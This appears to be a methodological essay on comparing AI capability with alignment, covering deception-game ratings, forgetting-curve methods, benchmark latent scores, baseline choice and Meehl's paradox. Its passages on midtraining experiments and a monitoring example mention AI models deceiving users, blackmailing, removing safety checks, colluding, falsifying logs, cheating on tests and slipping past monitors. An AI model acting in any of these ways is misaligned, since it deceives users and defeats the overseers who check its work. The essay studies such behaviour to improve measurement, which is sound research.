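Statisticians can estimate how much White gains from moving first in chess because they assume that a player is equally strong with either color. In a deception game, whether a model is equally strong in both roles is the question in dispute, so we can't assume it. Without that assumption, win rates can't determine h, the deceiver's built-in advantage, because raising h by 150 and lowering every deception rating by 150 leaves every predicted win rate the same.

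Take an invented example with an older and a newer model, which play each other and themselves:

| Deceiver | Detector | Deceiver wins |
|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 50% |
| Older | Newer | 36% |
| Newer | Older | 76% |
| Newer | Newer | 64% |

Two sets of ratings fit these results equally well:

| Assumed advantage h | Older model: D, T | Newer model: D, T | Older model's gap, D − T | Newer model's gap, D − T |
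|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1500, 1500 | 1700, 1600 | 0 | +100 |
| 150 | 1350, 1500 | 1550, 1600 | −150 | −50 |

The newer model is better at deceiving than at detecting if h is 0, and worse if h is 150. Playing more games would not settle which value of h is right. But the gap grows by 100 points from the older model to the newer one in both rows, because h applies equally to both models and cancels out.

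The same change is visible without ratings. When each model plays against itself, the deceiver wins 50% of the time with the older model and 64% with the newer one. If the rules are the same in both matches, the change in models must have favored the deceiver. The matches between the two models also show that both skills improved, deception by 200 points and detection by 100.

So a game like this can refute the claim that deception improves more than detection from one model to the next, but not the claim that a given model deceives better than it detects. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso in effect respect this limit when they plot one rating against the other, because they draw the dividing line through the average of the models. A model above the line has a larger gap in favor of deception than the average model in the study, but it may not be better at deception than at detection. *Scaling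 Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) likewise rates models separately as overseers and as evaders, and compares how steeply each rating rises with general ability. The starting heights of the ratings partly reflect which role the game favors.

Even the change in the gap depends on assumptions. One is that the rules help every deceiver equally. If a longer discussion helps only models that are good enough to use it, h differs between models and no longer cancels out. Another is that a single number can describe skill in each role. This would fail if one model's lies usually worked on detector P but not on Q, while another's usually worked on Q but not on P. No set of ratings can reproduce such results, just as none can rank rock, paper and scissors, an example Fang and colleagues give of a standard failure of the rating model.

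A rating also depends on the game it comes from. In *Among Us*, crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone, so the "detection" rating doesn't measure only detection. *SocialGym* (2026), which rates language models on many games, shows how much the choice of game can matter. When the ratings come only from games in which players choose moves from a table of payoffs, the small model Gemma3-4B comes second and the larger Gemma3-12B comes last, 166 points behind.

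### How far each quantity can go before it falls

Two psychologists found that memory scores fell by about the same amount after strong and weak learning, and concluded that people forget at the same rate in both cases. Geoffrey Loftus had already shown, in work on recall scores, how easily a change of scale reverses a comparison. To avoid this problem, his *Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (1985) suggested measuring how long performance takes to fall from one given level to another, instead of how much it falls in a given time.

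He explained the idea with radioactive decay. Two lumps of the same material, one of 20 units and one of 10, lose the same fraction of what remains each day. On the first day the large lump loses about 12.6 units and the small one about 6.3, so the large lump seems to decay faster. But after 0.69 days the large lump is down to 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small one did from the start. On a graph, its curve is the small lump's curve moved 0.69 days to the right.

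Loftus then looked at an experiment from 1929 in which people practiced a list for either 150% or 200% of the trials they needed for bare mastery. In the 150% group, recall took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 items to 2.05. The same drop took 4.1 days in the 200% group, so the better-learned material faded more slowly. This conclusion holds under any monotone transformation of the recall score, because stretching the vertical axis moves the two levels but doesn't change the days on which the curves reach them.

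The method requires tests at enough delays to show the shape of each curve, and the curves must cover some of the same levels. It also assumes that people with equal scores are in the same state of memory. Loftus doubted that this holds when one group learned by forming images and the other by repeating words. The psychologist Richard Bogartz later defined forgetting rate differently and concluded from existing data that it doesn't depend on how well people learned. Loftus and Bamber replied in *Learning-forgetting independence, unidimensional memory models, and feature models*, where they defended the method and argued that it distinguishes theories in which memory is a single quantity from theories in which it has several parts. The horizontal method solves the problem of the vertical scale, but researchers still have to agree on what "forgetting faster" means.

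Capability and alignment have no levels in common, so a tester has to set a separate limit for each. The tester can then compare the two on the horizontal axis, which might be time, task length or amount of shift. Capability already has such a measure, the time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate.

A developer could measure an alignment horizon in the same way. Suppose an assistant's success rate falls below 50% on tasks that take people more than 8 hours, and the share of tasks on which it does something its user did not intend passes 1% at 2 hours and 5% at 12 hours. Alignment fails first if the limit on unintended behavior is 1%, but capability fails first if the limit is 5%. Rescaling the scores or the hours changes neither answer. People can still disagree about how much unintended behavior is tolerable, but they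 can debate that before the test.

Saying that one ability fails before another requires only that the shifts on the horizontal axis have an order, but saying that it lasts twice as long requires a ratio scale, such as hours. Many distribution shifts don't even have an order. For example, nobody can say whether changing the contrast in CoinRun is a larger shift than moving the coin.

One remedy is to vary a single feature by degrees. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with adjustable limits on where the coin could appear in both training and testing. A tester could gradually move the coin away from its usual place and note when the agent stopped collecting it. But moving the coin leaves the obstacles unchanged, so it does little to test the agent's skill. A comparison that varies the coin's position would almost certainly favor skill,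 while one that varies contrast might do the opposite. A fair test needs a shift that could plausibly damage either ability.

Measurement error is a problem too. Loftus noted that a forgetting curve flattens near the bottom, where a small error in the score becomes a large error in the time. Alignment scores often flatten near the top, which causes the same problem. If unintended behavior rises from 0.8% to 1.2% of tasks between 1 hour and 4 hours, an error of 0.2 percentage points could move the point where it crosses 1% by an hour or more in either direction.

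### What each gain costs

A shared resource such as money, data or computing power can also serve as a common scale. A researcher measures how much of it is needed to bring skill and goals each to a stated level, instead of comparing the two directly. This method fits if "generalizes further" means that one of them takes less work to instill than the other.

CoinRun gives a rough illustration. Armstrong and colleagues trained an ordinary agent for 200 million steps, then tried to correct its goal with a proprietary method. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without being told whether it had earned any reward. From the saved images, an algorithm produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, the coin or the right-hand end of the level. A person picked the correct guess from a pair of pictures, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the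 original training. It then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13% for the ordinary agent.

Prevention also took only small changes to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that the goal carried over much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

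All this suggests that learning the correct goal takes little training compared with learning skill, at least in one small game whose designers knew exactly what was wrong. But the 200 million steps can't all be attributed to skill, because they taught the agent both to dodge monsters and to move right, and the correction worked on an agent that could already play. Accountants have the same problem with joint costs, such as when a sheep farmer can't divide the cost of feed between wool and meat. A researcher can instead measure how much extra training it takes to improve one quantity while the other stays fixed.

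The comparison also depends on which resource is counted. The correction took very few training steps, but it needed one answer from a person, whereas the original training needed none because the game supplied the reward automatically. Alignment could therefore take less computing power than capability but more human attention.

For large language models, there are estimates of what capability costs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a model's capability score C, which they infer from many benchmarks, to the amount of computation F used to train it:

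C = k ln F + b.

The constant k measures how much capability extra computation brings, and b measures how good the training methods are. Data from three families of Meta's LLaMA models give an estimate of 0.168 for k. A gain of 0.1 in capability therefore takes about 1.8 times as much computation, since e^(0.1/0.168) ≈ 1.8. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of about six a year. That estimate is very uncertain, and the combined data from the three families are consistent with anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

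An estimate of this sort could test a claim about speed. If the cost of reaching a stated level of capability falls sixfold in a year and the cost of reaching a stated level of alignment falls threefold, capability is getting cheaper faster. This holds whatever units are used for capability and alignment, because each figure is a ratio of two costs. Both levels still have to be specified, because "the cost of one more point of alignment" depends on the size of a point, which is arbitrary.

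### One score from many benchmarks

The capability score comes from a latent-ability model, which infers something nobody can observe directly from a pattern of test results. The data are 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the models took only some of the tests, so simple averages would be misleading. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

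where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark gets 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the scores best.

The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. Only ratios of differences are meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, o1-mini is about halfway from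 GPT-4 to GPT-5 whichever benchmark is used to set the scale.

This makes some claims about pace testable. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. With a break in the trend at April 2024, the rate was 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as fast. This unitless ratio fell just short of the twofold increase they required before calling a change an acceleration. Their method also produced false alarms an average of 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

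A single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than a single score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions about twice the weight without adding any new information.

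Adding alignment tests to the capability data would put both quantities on the same scale only if a single underlying factor explained both. A factor is an unobserved quantity that accounts for scores rising and falling together across models. One factor often explains capability scores well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models found three factors, although *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that its statistical fit fell below the usual standard.

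The evidence for alignment is more mixed. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behavior, such as admitting mistakes and accepting shutdown. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on others, which suggests a general alignment factor. But in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a single factor fitted badly and explained only 47% of the variation among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three factors: how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

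One likely reason for the difference is that the eight benchmarks include a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on this test, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. So alignment, like capability, may not vary along a single dimension.

Capability and safety also aren't reliably correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between them in a first set of 21 models, +0.07 in 19 models added later, and −0.16 in all 40. Within single companies, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. A shared factor that drove both should have produced a strong correlation that persisted in the later models.

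Even a perfect correlation between capability and alignment would not help to compare them. If one factor explained both, an AI model's capability would fix its alignment, and there would be no separate quantity that could lag behind. If they need two factors, each factor has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and there is still no exchange rate between them. A latent-ability model can therefore place two benchmarks for the same ability on a common scale, but not two abilities that vary separately.

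Statisticians often give two factors a common unit by measuring each in standard deviations across the models tested. A model might then be two standard deviations above average in capability and one above average in alignment. This supports a claim about how the model compares with the others tested, and adding fifty weak models to the study would change the figures. It can't show that capability is ahead of alignment in AI generally, because the average model scores zero on both by definition.

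The table lists, for each construction, relative claims that suitable data could refute and similar claims that the same data would leave open.

| Construction | Can test | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One test, scored for skill and for the goal | "When the coin moves, the agent keeps its skill and loses its goal" | "Skills survive unfamiliar situations better than goals do" |
| A game with a rating for each role | "In this game, newer models have gained more at deceiving than at detecting" | "This model is better at deceiving than at detecting" |
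| Distance before each falls to a set limit | "As tasks get longer, unintended behavior passes 1% before success falls below 50%" | "Alignment is more fragile than capability", with no limits or type of shift named |
| Cost of each gain | "This level of alignment takes less computing power than this level of capability" | "Alignment is easier than capability", with no levels or resource named |
| A latent-ability model | "Capability rose faster after April 2024 than before" | "Capability is rising faster than alignment" |

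## The choice of baseline

A common scale makes two quantities comparable, but it doesn't determine the baseline. Choosing a different baseline can reverse the conclusion even when the measurements stay the same.

The simplest baseline is random guessing. Suppose a developer gives an AI model two multiple-choice tests before and after a distribution shift. The skill test offers four answers to each question, and the alignment test offers two actions, one of which the developer intends. The skill score falls from 85% to 55%, and the alignment score from 90% to 65%. Measured from zero, skill falls by 35% and alignment by 28%, so alignment holds up better. But random guessing would score 25% on the skill test and 50% on the alignment test. Measured from chance, skill falls from 60 points to 30, a loss of half, while alignment falls from 40 points to 15, a loss of more than 60%, so skill holds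 up better.

Chance is a natural baseline for skill, because a model without the skill can still guess. It suits alignment less well, because a model that reliably chose the wrong one of the two actions would score close to zero, while choosing at random would score about 50%.

Results that Tice and colleagues published in 2026 look different depending on the baseline. They trained some language models on documents about AIs that misbehave and others on documents about AIs that behave well. On two-choice questions, the first group picked the aligned action about 60% of the time and the second about 75%. The documents about misbehavior look harmful if the second group is the baseline, but the models trained on them still chose the aligned action more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

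### An untreated model

To learn what such documents do to a model, a researcher also needs a model that never saw them. Tomek Korbak and colleagues included one when they tried the method on a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They reported the results in March 2026 in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*

Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training on text and the later training that improves its reasoning. The team made three versions of the model. The first trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose an aligned action. These contained about 340 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The second trained on the same amount of text about AIs that choose a misaligned action, and the third skipped midtraining. The documents included news articles, lectures and science fiction, and explained why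 the AI chose as it did.

All three versions then went through the same further training, including reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training, which might have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The versions ended up about equally capable.

The team tested alignment in three settings, each further from the documents than the last. The first used Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions. The second used seven chat tests on matters such as deceiving users, blackmailing someone and removing safety checks. The third used agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions, to check for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on programming problems that had no honest solution.

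| Tests | Aligned documents compared with no documents | Aligned documents compared with misaligned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | Better | Better, by a wider gap |
| Chat | Equal or better on all seven tests | Similar on five tests, better on one, worse on one |
| Agentic | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

On the chat tests, a supporter of the method could correctly report that aligned documents helped, and a critic could correctly report that it made no consistent difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. The supporter would be using the untreated version as the baseline, which tests whether adding the documents helps, while the critic would be using the version with misaligned documents, which tests whether the good behavior described is what helps. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may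 have made alignment more prominent for the model.

The misaligned documents are not a neutral control, though, because they lowered the model's score on the two-choice questions below that of the untreated version. The gap between the two treated versions therefore combines a benefit from one set of documents with harm from the other. A fourth version, trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject such as gardening, would have shown whether text about AI has any special effect.

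Each version's own earlier state is another baseline in the same experiment. Scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except the one for blackmail, although that training was not explicitly aimed at improving alignment. Someone who compared only the start and end of this stage could conclude that training for capability improves alignment, but would learn nothing about the documents.

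On the agentic tests, the version with aligned documents did no better on average in either comparison. It did best on tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on a test of verifying long documents.

### Scores near the ceiling

All three of OpenAI's versions scored much higher on the two-choice questions than Tice and colleagues' models, with smaller gaps between versions. The documents may have influenced this model less, but high scores also leave less room for a gap. If the untreated version had scored 95%, for example, aligned documents could have added at most 5 points, while misaligned documents could have removed up to 95.

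This ceiling effect also distorts comparisons between capability and alignment. Suppose capability starts at 40% and alignment at 98%. Alignment can gain at most 2 percentage points, so a 3-point gain in capability is enough to exceed it. Alignment can also lose up to 98 points, while capability can lose only 40. Measuring change in percentage points is therefore biased against alignment whether scores rise or fall. Someone who claims that capability generalizes further has to show that the result isn't just a consequence of the starting scores.

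Converting the scores to log-odds removes the upper limit, but it can't recover differences that a test was too easy to reveal, whereas a harder test can. Measurements of capability have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons for a success rate of 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model completed so many of the available tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The improvement over Opus 4.5 could therefore be anything from almost nothing to thirteenfold, which is too wide a range to show whether alignment had kept up.

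### Earlier models, people and averages

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 uses the previous model generation as its baseline. This baseline moves with every release, so it can hide a slow decline. If a company accepts a loss of up to 2 points of honesty from one model to the next, and each new model loses 1, no release fails the comparison, but the tenth successor is 10 points less honest than the original. Two people could disagree about whether alignment at this company is holding steady or declining only because they used different models as the baseline.

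Human performance doesn't change when a company releases a new model, but it depends on which humans are tested. In an invented example, a model solves 70% of a set of programming problems and answers honestly in 90% of a set of awkward situations. Laypeople score 10% and 95%, and professional programmers score 80% and 95%. Compared with laypeople, the model is 60 points ahead in skill and 5 points behind in honesty. Compared with professionals, it is 10 points behind in skill and 5 behind in honesty. So whether the model's skill or its honesty compares better with people's depends on who took the test.

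Even once the group of people is chosen, their performance is hard to measure. METR takes the average time of people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failures into account, which raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when we compare one model with the next, so such errors affect claims about growth less than claims about how models compare with people. However, ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the growth rate too.

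Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The starting point matters, then, when someone claims that alignment failed to keep pace with a tenfold rise in capability.

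The average of the models tested is a weaker baseline for this purpose because it hides changes that all the models share. If every model became 10 points less honest over a year, each model's distance from the average would stay the same.

### Equal effort

None of the baselines so far account for how much work went into each quantity. One argument for expecting capabilities to generalize further than alignment is that developers will put much more effort into them. Capabilities are more profitable to improve, at least early on, and data about the world in general are cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want. The argument also assumes that alignment doesn't improve so much more per unit of effort that it makes up for the difference.

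This argument concerns total progress, and it could succeed even if alignment were easier to improve than capability. Suppose a company sets a target for each and spends $90 million on capability and $10 million on alignment. After a year it is 45% of the way to its capability target and 20% of the way to its alignment target. Capability has made more total progress, but alignment advanced 2 percentage points per million dollars, compared with 0.5 for capability.

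Even that comparison may be unfair to capability, since the first dollars often buy the easiest improvements. If the first $10 million spent on capability brought it 25% of the way, then capability was ahead at equal spending. Its average progress per dollar would be lower only because the company then spent another $80 million on harder problems.

Different observations would refute these claims. If alignment reached its target first under the budgets that companies set, the claim about total progress would be false. Refuting the claim about equal effort would take an experiment in which both got the same budget and alignment went further. Such an experiment might never happen in the normal course of business.

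People on both sides sometimes answer a claim about alignment's total progress with evidence about its progress per dollar or token, or the reverse. Optimists have pointed out that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost millions of dollars, while further training it to summarize text the way people wanted cost only thousands. This is some evidence that alignment is cheap once a capable model exists, but it doesn't answer a pessimist who expects alignment to fall behind because companies won't pay for enough of it. Similarly, the weak effect of OpenAI's 340 million tokens of documents about alignment doesn't show that such documents achieve less per token than capability training does. OpenAI notes that the amount may have been too small.

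Testing a claim about effort requires knowing how much effort there was, and companies rarely publish this. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### A claim that states its baseline

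That check became part of a larger review, in which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a computer program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR considers the twofold estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

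Unlike the two lead claims, this one specifies the quantity, relation, size, domain and baseline period. Most of the published support comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, much as Ho and colleagues did. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the baseline period, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

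This ratio doesn't depend on the unit of capability, but it does depend on which models and dates count as "before". Across METR's alternative analyses it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the publicly released models alone could fit steady progress with one jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of pace, and got a ratio of 1.63. All of these ratios are above 1 but some are below 2, so they support the claim that progress sped up more strongly than the claim that it doubled.

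METR's estimate describes a period that is already over, so new measurements of that period could refute it, but a slowdown in 2027 would not. The recent trend on the graph is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If someone retested Anthropic's older models and found that the earlier rate was 25, with the recent rate unchanged, the ratio would be about 1.2. That would count against "about twice as fast" but not against "faster". An earlier rate of 29 would refute both claims.

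The claim has a fairly clear falsification condition, but only people with access to Anthropic's data can fully apply it. METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can redraw the published graph, as dprkay did. But if they get 1.3, METR can reply that the redacted evidence supports a higher figure, and readers cannot check whether it does.

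Restating the result as "AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research" would change the baseline to the pace Anthropic would have today without help from AI. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and a fifth of the increase would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

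Measuring progress against research effort gives yet another answer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be multiplying the labor of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Progress grows less than labor because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and because the easy improvements run out sooner when work goes faster. On this estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain, progress per year has doubled while progress per unit of research labor has fallen by about four-fifths.

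### Changing the baseline after the result

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration that uses a slightly different baseline from METR's. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If AI was already contributing substantially by 2025, METR's baseline period is partly too late for this purpose. If Anthropic progressed faster for a sustained stretch within or before that period, METR's average rate is too low.

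Such details matter when a result is close to a threshold. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that a private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. If the earlier rate, used as the baseline, had been 1.5% lower, the factor would have been 2.

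Anthropic's policy took effect in July, so the company had stated its baseline before METR reported. By starting the comparison a few months earlier or later, a company that picked its baseline afterward could often choose whether the threshold was met. The policy's wording still leaves some room for this, because someone has to decide how long a "sustained" rate must last and when AI began to contribute "much".

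Changing the baseline after seeing the results can make a failed prediction look correct. Suppose someone predicts that aligned documents will improve a model's behavior in chat more than misaligned ones do, and OpenAI's results show that they don't. The person could still say that the documents worked because the model did better than one that saw no documents. That is true, but the prediction compared aligned documents with misaligned ones, so it still failed. A critic could cheat in the opposite way by agreeing to accept any improvement over no documents, then demanding an improvement over misaligned ones.

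Some changes of baseline are legitimate because the old reference point was badly measured or poorly chosen. ErnestScribbler's recalculation is a good example. It corrected a baseline that ignored failed human attempts, which was a flaw whichever way the correction moved the results. The correction covered all the models, and readers can see how far it moved each result. Another safeguard is to choose the baseline period by a rule. One method in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a statistical criterion to determine whether a trend has a break and where, so the analyst can't pick a convenient date.

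A new baseline can also lead to a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist responded to METR by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same change in training methods a year later.

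This comparison was made after the result was known, but it suggests a new test. A one-time change in training should leave Anthropic's progress on a new, steeper straight line. Help from AI systems that keep getting better should keep making the line steeper, unless further improvements get harder to find about as fast as the systems get better. The scores that prompted the new explanation can't confirm it, so the test needs models Anthropic hasn't built yet.

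## Why a direction without a size is hard to refute

"Anthropic's progress sped up" is a safer claim than "Anthropic's progress doubled" because it rules out less.

Claims about AI that give a direction without a size are rarely refuted clearly, partly because people treat small results for and against them differently. In principle, such claims should be easy to refute, because any clear result showing that B is greater than A contradicts the claim that A is greater than B, as in Foucault's experiment with light.

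Suppose a company uses a monitoring program to catch AI agents that break its rules, and a critic claims that newer models get past the monitor more often than older ones. In tests, an older model gets past it in 20% of attempts. If a newer model does so in 20.1%, the critic can say that the prediction came true. If the newer model does so in only 19%, the critic can attribute the difference to noise, say that the testers chose unrealistic attempts, or, if the claim has no deadline, say that the rise is still to come. The company can defend the opposite claim, that its newer models are easier to catch, in the same ways.

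The claim also can't guide a decision, because it gives no size. The critic probably wants the company to stop relying on the monitor. A rise in missed attempts from 20% to 60% might justify that, but "more often" would also be true of a rise from 20% to 20.1%, which is one more missed attempt in a thousand and hardly a reason to stop.

### Meehl's paradox

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that better experiments make directional predictions even harder to refute.

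His premise was that two groups of people are almost never exactly equal in anything. Suppose a psychologist groups children by their fathers' religion and compares how fast they name colors. Even these seemingly unrelated things are connected, because religion is correlated with social class, and class affects vocabulary and the wish to do well at school tasks. The groups would have exactly the same average only if every such influence were equal in both or the differences canceled perfectly.

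Meehl then imagined one urn full of theories and another full of experiments. A researcher draws one of each at random and declares, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. Because the groups always differ, and the theory has nothing to do with which way, the prediction is correct half the time. Small or crude experiments will miss many of these differences, so the chance that a worthless theory succeeds is about

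½ × (the chance that the experiment detects the difference).

The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Larger samples and better instruments bring power closer to 1, which brings a worthless theory's chance of passing a test of its predicted direction closer to ½.

In physics, theories more often predict a value. Suppose a theory predicts a reading of 100 and, without the theory, any reading from 0 to 200 would be equally likely. If the instrument is accurate to within 10 units, a worthless theory has about a 10% chance of passing. If it is accurate to within 1 unit, the chance is about 1%. Better measurement makes this test harder to pass but the directional test easier. Meehl compared the directional test to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on April 17 in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

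The paradox isn't specific to one field. Swoyer and Monson (1975) observed that Meehl's complaint is about predictions of a direction rather than a value, and that directional predictions are more common in psychology. Research on AI contains both kinds. As measurements improve, a worthless theory that predicts "Anthropic's progress doubled" becomes less likely to pass, while the chance of passing approaches one half for a worthless theory that predicts only "Anthropic's progress sped up".

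More data also make a wrong direction easier to expose. If newer models are in fact easier to catch, a large enough test will show it, and the critic's claim will fail. But Meehl argues that passing is weak evidence for any theory, because half of all worthless theories will pass a perfect test of direction.

### The crud factor

Meehl had data to support the premise that nothing is exactly equal. In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave 57,000 high school seniors a questionnaire about their families, schools, plans and hobbies. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken took 45 of the variables and compared all 990 pairs. Meehl (1990) reports in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that 92% of the pairs showed a statistically significant relationship, meaning one larger than chance in sampling would easily produce. For example, 67% of the students from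 one Lutheran church body played an instrument or sang, compared with 58% from another.

Meehl used the term "crud factor" for this tendency of everything to correlate with everything else. The correlations are real, but their causes usually have nothing to do with the theory a researcher is testing.

Meehl also calculated how often the crud factor would make a worthless theory look good. Suppose the average correlation between two variables in some field is 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A researcher compares two groups of 37 people, which Meehl found to be a typical size. The study then has about a 64% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. A direction chosen at random is right half the time, so the study would support a worthless theory about 32% of the time. The 5% risk that psychologists usually assume applies only if the true difference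 is zero.

Meehl did not think the crud factor was always tiny, though according to *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), researchers often invoke it to dismiss effects that are statistically significant but tiny. The scales of one widely used personality test typically correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.40, although its designers built them to detect different disorders. A theory should therefore have to beat the correlations usual in its field, not just zero.

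Meehl's 1990 argument doesn't apply to pure experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to treatments. In his farming example, if fertilized plots grow more corn than unfertilized ones, hardly anyone can think of an explanation other than the fertilizer, so confirming the direction nearly proves the claim. But for a typical correlation in psychology, he thought a group of graduate students could come up with a dozen rival explanations in a morning.

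OpenAI's experiment on midtraining resembles a farming trial, because the model versions differed only in the documents they saw. A comparison of models from several companies is more like the Minnesota questionnaire, because the models differ in size, data and training methods. If alignment scores fell more than capability scores across such a group, the result would fit Soares's explanation that nothing pulls a system's objectives toward the ones its developers prefer, but it would also fit too little alignment training, or an alignment test that happened to contain a harder shift than the capability test.

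### How much a correct direction is worth

Confirming a predicted direction can do little to persuade people, as a small survey showed. The psychologist Sapolsky proposed that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that women conceive through the mouth, and that these patients tend both to have eating disorders and to see frogs in inkblots. In a hospital, 19 of 31 patients who saw frogs had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not see frogs. In *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, Lykken (1968) reported asking 20 colleagues how probable they found the theory. Their median answer was 1% both before and after they learned the result.

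Probability theory suggests that they were nearly right. Let U be a model in which the difference could go either way, with even odds. Let H be the claim that it is positive, with the same expectations as U about how large a positive difference would be. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and it measures how strongly the data favor the first. If q is the probability that U gives to a positive difference after the data are in, then

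Bayes factor of H against U = q / ½ = 2q.

Since q cannot exceed 1, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 2. Confirming the direction can therefore at most double the odds of H against U, however large the sample. A theory that starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) can reach odds of at most 2 to 99, or just under 2%.

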